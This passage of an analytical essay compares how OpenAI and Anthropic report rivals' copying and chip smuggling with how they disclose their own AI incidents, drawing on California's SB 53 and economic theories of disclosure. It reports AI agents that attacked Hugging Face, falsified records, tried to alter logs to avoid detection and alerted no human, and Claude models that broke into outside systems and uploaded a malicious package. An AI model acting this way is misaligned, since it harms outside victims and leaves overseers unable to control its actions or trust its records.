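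That last omission is strange, because OpenAI's spokesperson had already told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with the authorities. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid discussing a criminal investigation, and the FBI had also declined to comment. Even so, OpenAI could have confirmed the contact to members of Congress.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some had falsified records of what they were doing, and none had alerted a human.

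However, OpenAI set narrow terms for this investigation. Casar complained that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and did not see all the models' output. They could examine only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later part of the break-in at OpenAI itself. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the models did, but it can't show what OpenAI's managers knew or when. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

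State officials then used subpoenas to compel OpenAI to provide information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August. California's attorney general also subpoenaed it, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the Delaware Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, had done the same by early November. Because OpenAI must comply with these subpoenas, what it discloses under them is little evidence of its willingness to report.

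### Claude in other companies' systems

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

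Anthropic blamed its models' behavior as well as the mistake. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Testers working for the British government separately reported a fifth case involving Anthropic's models.

Judging by the sequence, OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic's. Meta also disclosed a similar incident within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta are unlikely to have independently chosen the same fortnight to announce failures of a kind rarely announced before. Most likely, OpenAI's news led them to search their own records. Anthropic might instead have found the first incidents earlier and published them only once OpenAI had taken most of the criticism.

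These explanations imply very different reporting lags. If Anthropic found the incidents in a search that began after 21 July, it published the first of them quickly, within nine days. But the break-ins would then have gone unnoticed until a competitor's embarrassment gave Anthropic a reason to look. The incident with Mythos 5 was probably no more than a few months old, because the model was one of Anthropic's two newest in June. It is not publicly clear when Anthropic first told American officials about any of the four incidents, so this case can show how it treats the public but not how quickly it informs the government.

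Anthropic had also disclosed a milder case. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message. KQED reported that the model did so and then went further than the researcher had asked. In late July, KQED could find only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed failures of this kind. The other developers may have had no such failures, or may not have disclosed them.

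### What the law required

The main American law on such reports is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Counsel Stack's copy of the statute gives both deadlines.

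Few events count as critical safety incidents. The table applies the four categories to the attack on Hugging Face and to a distillation campaign like the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

| Reportable incident | The attack on Hugging Face | A distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No, nobody is known to have been hurt | No, distillers collect answers rather than weights |
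| A catastrophic risk comes about, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Not without harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury | No, for lack of an injury | No, the developer still controls its model |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test meant to produce this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | No, it is the customer who deceives the developer |

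A developer therefore has no duty under SB 53 to report ordinary distillation, however many exchanges it involves. The law would not have covered the other cases here either. The 2023 hacker took no weights, and the 2025 espionage and Claude's 2026 intrusions are not known to have killed or injured anyone. Under California law, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on Chinese rivals were voluntary, as was nearly everything they have disclosed about themselves.

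The fourth category is the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that it arguably did not apply. They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means available. They thought the exception for tests was less of an obstacle, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, so the same doubts arise there.

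Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified records and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. Their finding makes the argument for deception much stronger than it was in July. OpenAI itself now describes the incident as a warning that models could escape human control, which also makes it easier to argue that the condition about catastrophic risk was met. The state did not publicly change its position. In a statement that Mission Local published in September, its spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

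A mandatory report might have revealed little. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to file. The form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI published more than that on 21 July. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

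Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI might have described the research model in one of these summaries, which are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

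Federal law required even less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or setting out how to report one. The White House had a new framework for overseeing powerful models before release, but the final version did not include a process for reporting incidents publicly. The administration kept the document so secret that companies' representatives could not photograph it at the meeting where they saw it. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but those reports go to European regulators and do not directly inform officials in Washington.

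OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53. It had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's request counts in its favour because a broader duty would apply to its own failures. But the duty would also bind competitors, and OpenAI made the request when some tightening already looked likely.

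On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules for AI (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, that California still needed to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt. By that standard, what OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have been reportable before the models attacked anyone.

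### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, the two companies also told the US government that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They then told the public on 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

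Some outside evidence supports this account. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer cryptography. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had heard about the discovery from the Americans, confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials therefore knew at least three days before the companies' announcement. The reporting lag is unknown without the dates when the models found the weaknesses.

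The statement most resembles the ordinary practice of security researchers, who tell those able to fix a flaw before they tell everyone else. It accuses nobody of wrongdoing, so it is not a report on a rival. It is not a self-report either, because the flaws lie in mathematics that other people devised and much of the world uses, and the models found them without breaking into anything.

Telling the government first was also easy to justify because early publication could have helped attackers, and the discovery was good publicity for the capabilities of the companies' unreleased models. The case shows that both companies can bring sensitive findings to officials before the press has them, but it is little evidence of how they report their own mistakes.

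## How do the two kinds of report compare, and what could explain the difference?

OpenAI and Anthropic made five main reports on rivals between early 2025 and June 2026. They also had at least five failures of their own to report between 2023 and September 2026. The table compares the two groups, starting with the reporting lag.

| Case | Lag | Who discovered it | Who heard about it | Voluntary? | Detail | Policy request |
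|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival: DeepSeek's copying (OpenAI, 2025) | Perhaps one to four months | Reportedly Microsoft | House China committee | Unknown | Name and methods, no counts | None in the published paragraph |
| Rival: DeepSeek's copying (OpenAI, February 2026) | Unknown | OpenAI | House China committee | Apparently | Name and methods, no dates | Help against distillation, by implication |
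| Rival: chip smuggling (Anthropic, April 2025) | Not measurable, as the cases were already public | Customs officers, prosecutors, reporters | Commerce Department | Yes | Names and sums, some wrong | A stricter Diffusion Rule |
| Rival: copying by three laboratories (Anthropic, February 2026) | Unknown | Anthropic | The public; unnamed authorities | Yes | Names, counts and methods, no dates | Chip controls |
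| Rival: copying by Alibaba (Anthropic, June 2026) | At most 49 days | Anthropic | Two senators; the White House | Yes | Name, counts and dates | Chip controls, shared intelligence, penalties |
| Own: intruder in OpenAI's forum (2023) | No known report after 15 months | Unknown | Nobody known in government | No, a newspaper revealed it | Very little | None |
| Own: espionage with Claude (2025) | About ten days at most | Anthropic | Unnamed authorities | Yes | Scale and methods, no victims' names | None known |
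| Own: attack on Hugging Face (2026) | Probably days from 20 July, but about eight weeks from late May | Hugging Face | Unnamed authorities | Partly | Extensive by late August | A tougher California law, a month later |
| Own: OpenAI model's escape to GitHub (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | The public | Apparently | Some | None known |
| Own: Claude's intrusions into outside systems (2026) | Unknown | Anthropic | Affected organisations; the public | Yes, after OpenAI's disclosure | Extensive | None known |

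In the last case, only the time Anthropic took to tell the government is unknown. Anthropic says it began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, and identified three intrusions the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it could not reach one of them, and told the public on 30 July. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic therefore took about three months to find them, then announced them within a week.

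The companies were not clearly faster to report on rivals than on their own failures. Half of the ten lags are unknown or can't be measured, and the shortest one with reasonable evidence is for a failure, the use of Claude for espionage. OpenAI seems to have been slow to make both kinds of report.

Outside pressure differs more between the two kinds of report. Outsiders exposed two of the five failures before the company admitted them, and none of the reports on rivals is known to have begun that way. But if two such cases were distributed at random among the ten, both would be failures 22 per cent of the time (10 of 45 arrangements). The count also depends on a judgement about the DeepSeek case, because reporters already had the story when OpenAI first spoke about it in public.

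The companies also did not always give more detail about rivals. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack is over 30 pages long, but only one paragraph of its 2025 letter about DeepSeek is public. However, OpenAI published the technical report after members of Congress and 15 attorneys general demanded answers.

The clearest difference is in the policy requests. Four of the five reports on rivals came with a request or an argument for a policy, compared with one of the five reports on a company's own failures, and OpenAI made that request a month later. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a company that has caught someone copying its model will want help to stop it, whereas the obvious remedy for its own failure is a rule that restricts the company.

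### When does it pay to report?

A simple formula captures the incentive. A company does better to report an event than to keep quiet when

B + pP > C

where B is what it gains by reporting, such as officials' sympathy or a policy it wants, and C is what reporting costs it, such as lawsuits or lost customers. The chance that the event will come out anyway is p, and P is the extra penalty the company would then suffer for having hidden it.

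Suppose, with invented numbers, that accusing a rival brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 2. The company will accuse the rival even if nobody else would ever have found out (p = 0), because 10 is more than 2. Now suppose that admitting a failure brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 8, and that the penalty for a failed cover-up is 12. The company will admit the failure only if 1 + 12p is more than 8, so p must exceed 7/12, or about 0.58. If it thinks there is an even chance of exposure, it will stay silent.

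OpenAI faced a much higher chance of exposure than that in July 2026. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The victim already had a clue leading to OpenAI, so p was close to 1. OpenAI's announcement the next day is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if nobody could have traced the attack.

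Admitting the failure also caused OpenAI trouble, while accusing DeepSeek had caused it nothing comparable. Two days after the announcement, members of Congress proposed two bills, one to let officials order the shutdown of dangerous models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). States then opened investigations, and Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. Some of this trouble came from the attack itself and would have followed however the news came out.

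OpenAI had reported one part of the problem much sooner. On 5 July it found that its agents had taken control of Artifactory, the program it used to supply them with software packages. The next day it told Artifactory's maker, the software company JFrog, about the flaw the agents had exploited. The report was prompt and useful. It also fits the formula, because reporting a flaw in another company's product does OpenAI little harm. Nobody has shown that OpenAI told the government at that point that its own models had exploited the flaw.

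Anthropic's disclosure in July is harder to explain with these numbers. IntelliNews reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed Claude's intrusions, so Anthropic might have been able to keep them secret. But OpenAI's announcement had probably changed the incentives. Reporters and politicians were now asking about such incidents, and Anthropic could look candid compared with a competitor that had been caught by a victim. If the gain from reporting rose from 1 to 4, Anthropic would disclose once p exceeded 0.33.

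The formula is weak because it is so easy to rescue in this way. Nobody outside the companies can measure B, C or P, so a critic can choose values to fit almost any decision. The formula is more useful for predicting what would happen if conditions changed. For example, outside testing raises p, so it should lead to more admissions, because a company that expects evaluators to find an incident has less to gain from staying silent about it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). The letter also mentions a separate incident with OpenAI's models that Irregular, an outside evaluator, identified.

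### Why officials can't simply assume the worst

Economists once had a strong argument that companies would disclose bad news even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of it in 1981. Suppose that five AI developers have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents, and each can prove its number. The developer with none announces it. Officials then assume that the four silent developers have had 2.5 incidents on average, so the developer with one incident gains by announcing its number too. The average for the remaining three is now 3, so the developer with two incidents also gains by disclosing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer is left, and officials know its number without being told.

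Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) set out the two assumptions the argument needs. The first is that the company always has the information and its audience knows this. The second is that disclosing the information does not itself burden the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that a company may also stay silent because it is unsure what its audience wants. An AI developer could have this problem in Washington, where one official might see a model's hacking skills as evidence of American strength and another might see them as grounds for restrictions.

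The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can be better off disclosing mild bad news and withholding worse news if its audience can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Suppose officials see a one in ten chance that a silent developer is concealing a failure, and that a concealed failure would do 50 points of damage to its reputation on average. Silence then does 5 points of damage. The developer is better off admitting a failure that would do 3 points of damage but concealing one that would do 80, because officials can't distinguish silent developers that have had a failure from those that haven't.

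Dye's assumption fits AI developers better than Grossman's and Milgrom's. A developer often doesn't know how its models have behaved in millions of test runs, and officials know even less. According to KQED, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often models went rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. By contrast, an accusation against a rival is good news for the company making it, so the company has no reason to withhold it under any of these theories.

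### What companies did about cyberattacks

Dye's theory implies that companies will admit small failures and hide large ones. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found signs of this among companies that hackers had attacked (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

The researchers studied 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company said nothing for at least two days after learning of the attack, and an outsider then exposed it. In the remaining 86, the company said the attack had been immaterial. The researchers estimated how serious each attack was from the fall in the company's share price, adjusted for market-wide movements.

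Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 per cent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, but by 3.56 per cent in the month after an outsider revealed one the company had withheld. The researchers concluded that companies had hidden the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the secrecy, which would exaggerate the difference in severity. An index of severity based partly on the type and number of records stolen largely avoids this problem. Withheld attacks scored 4.92 out of 10 on it and disclosed ones 4.32, a much smaller gap that was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

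The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors had to be before managers would speak. They assumed that the losses companies disclosed were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit. An average of 0.72 per cent then implies a maximum of 1.44 per cent. If investors think there is a probability *q* that a silent company is hiding an attack, silence costs it *q* × 3.56 per cent. Managers are indifferent between speaking and staying silent when

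*q* × 3.56 = 1.44

which gives a *q* of about 0.40. Below that level of suspicion, hiding an attack pays. This is close to the invented threshold of 0.58 only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things. One is the chance that the truth will come out, and the other is how strongly the audience already suspects it.

Companies that withheld information about attacks were followed by about 10 financial analysts on average, compared with 14 for companies that disclosed them. This supports the idea that scrutiny encourages disclosure. The researchers thought the real reason for withholding was probably fear of lawsuits, but they found that companies in the technology industry, where lawsuits are a high risk, were more likely to disclose. The risk of lawsuits can therefore discourage or encourage disclosure, because admitting an attack invites lawsuits but a failed cover-up can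 make them worse.

In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied managers who traded their company's shares before an attack became public. Managers were less likely to do this when state law clearly required them to report attacks, and more likely when disclosure was left to their discretion. The study was about insider trading, not how quickly companies report, but it suggests that clear duties change what managers do with bad news. California's law on AI incidents leaves much to the developer's judgement, such as whether a model's deception shows a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe.

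These findings apply only partly to AI developers. The companies in the sample had shareholders to inform and a legal duty to disclose attacks that materially damaged their business. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned during the events in the table, and they were deciding what to tell officials. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody revealed, which is a problem for any study of secrecy.

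### The gain from a rival's higher costs

The usual economic explanation for why a company would gain much from accusing a competitor comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs*. In it, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, even if they survive. A company that cuts prices to drive out a competitor loses money first, but one that raises a competitor's costs benefits immediately. Their example was a compulsory product standard that shuts out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

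The tactic is profitable if it lets the company raise its price by more than its own costs increase. Suppose stricter controls make a Chinese developer's service so much more expensive that an American developer can charge $2 more for the same amount of use without losing customers. If the controls add 50 cents to the American developer's own costs for that use, it gains $1.50.

Chip controls fit this description well, because Chinese laboratories bear most of the cost and American ones can still buy chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic again urged tighter controls in July 2026, on the grounds that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Salop and Scheffman's theory explains why a company would have a motive to report copying and smuggling, but it can't be used to judge whether they happened, since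 a company can also profit from a true accusation.

A company can also raise its rivals' costs after its own failure. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might protect OpenAI's head start by creating an obstacle for competitors. A large developer can spread compliance costs over far more revenue than a small one can.

### Could something other than rivalry explain it?

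A developer runs little risk of being sued when it reports an outsider's attack on it, but it may become the defendant if its own model attacks someone. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's models did. Chaudhry thought this would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which might also apply to some distillers. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and intent matters a great deal in criminal law, but its lawyers would still have had reason to worry.

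If legal risk is the main explanation, developers should report ordinary criminals as readily as they report competitors. There is some evidence that Anthropic has done so. Its September 2026 report covered scams, surveillance and influence operations as well as copying by Alibaba and others, and Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". It had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025, so it does not report misuse only when a rival is at fault. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is evidence against the legal explanation, because it did not tell the FBI that an outsider had broken into its staff forum, even though OpenAI was the victim.

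Another possible explanation is that the companies didn't know what had happened. On 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. This suggests that OpenAI's security team didn't yet know its models were responsible, though some staff may have suspected it. Similarly, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search of its records, which covered 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

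If ignorance rather than self-interest explains the lag, developers should report their own failures as quickly as rivals' wrongdoing, counting from when someone responsible understood the event. Anthropic's record fits this, since it published six days after discovery. OpenAI's record is less clear. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned it of suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test need not stop. They knew that something was wrong, but may not have known that it could endanger another company.

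A company may not know about its own misconduct because it has little incentive to look for it. Anthropic has systems to detect distillers among its customers, but it searched its own test records for intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that looks harder for other people's misconduct than for its own will have more of other people's to report, even if it hides nothing. Comparing what the companies spend on the two kinds of monitoring would help show how much this matters, but neither has published those figures.

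Lawyers may also discourage companies from sharing information during an investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, outside lawyers took part in the response, and the security firm CrowdStrike was among the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire experts through their lawyers, which can help keep the experts' work confidential in court. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the attack because the company was still investigating, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI promised a technical report after completing its review.

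If legal caution were the real reason, OpenAI should have become more open once the review ended, and it largely did. It published the report on 26 August, including embarrassing details. But its reply to members of Congress five days later still did not name any agency it had informed, perhaps because Alabama had just subpoenaed it. Lawyers also have reason to be careful about accusing others, and OpenAI hedged its first remarks about DeepSeek. By its February 2026 memo, OpenAI was more definite but had not published its evidence.

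Sincere concern about China is the hardest explanation to separate from self-interest. Someone who believed that Chinese AI threatened the United States would report distillation, name the companies and ask for chip controls. They would also do it shortly before a hearing or a decision, when officials were most likely to act, so we can't use timing to tell concern from opportunism.

A report about China would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it hurt no competitor or embarrassed the company making it. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage meets both conditions. The accused were state-sponsored hackers rather than a rival laboratory, and Anthropic had to admit that they had got Claude to do most of the work. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic is sincere, even though the account also supported its policy arguments.

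A company worried about China should also tell officials about its own weaknesses that China could exploit. OpenAI did not do this after the 2023 intrusion, although its employee Leopold Aschenbrenner was concerned that a state such as China could have got into its messaging systems just as easily, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intrusion came well before OpenAI's campaign against DeepSeek, so it is weaker evidence about its motives in 2025 and 2026.

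These explanations can all be partly true. An employee who fears China may write the letter to Congress, an executive may approve it because it helps the business, and a lawyer may let it through because it carries little risk. The company's internal messages might show which consideration was decisive. The state subpoenas over Hugging Face could reveal some of these messages, but only OpenAI's messages about its own failures.

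### What private briefings hide

All these comparisons rely on public information, which the formula suggests is a distorted sample. Publicity makes an accusation against a rival more valuable and an admission more damaging, so a company has reason to make its accusations publicly and its admissions confidentially. If confidentiality reduced the harm of an admission from 8 to 3 in the earlier example, the company would make it whenever p exceeded about 0.17. OpenAI and Anthropic might have told officials about many failures that no one else has heard of.

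Outsiders can establish little even about an incident as famous as the Hugging Face case. The FBI refused to comment, and the White House's cyber office had not replied to The National when it published its story. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken with OpenAI employees after the announcement. Reuters reported his statement on 23 July, so OpenAI had spoken to at least one member of Congress within three days of connecting its models to the attack. Any earlier conversation with an agency remains unconfirmed.

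Developers may also have reported on rivals in private briefings. OpenAI may have briefed policymakers about DeepSeek in early 2025, for example, or Anthropic about Alibaba before its letter. The gap between the two kinds of report could therefore be smaller or larger than it appears from public reports.

Failures that a company reported to nobody leave no public record, and federal law doesn't require developers to report them. Copying by a rival can also go unreported, but a company that discovers it has much less reason to keep it secret.
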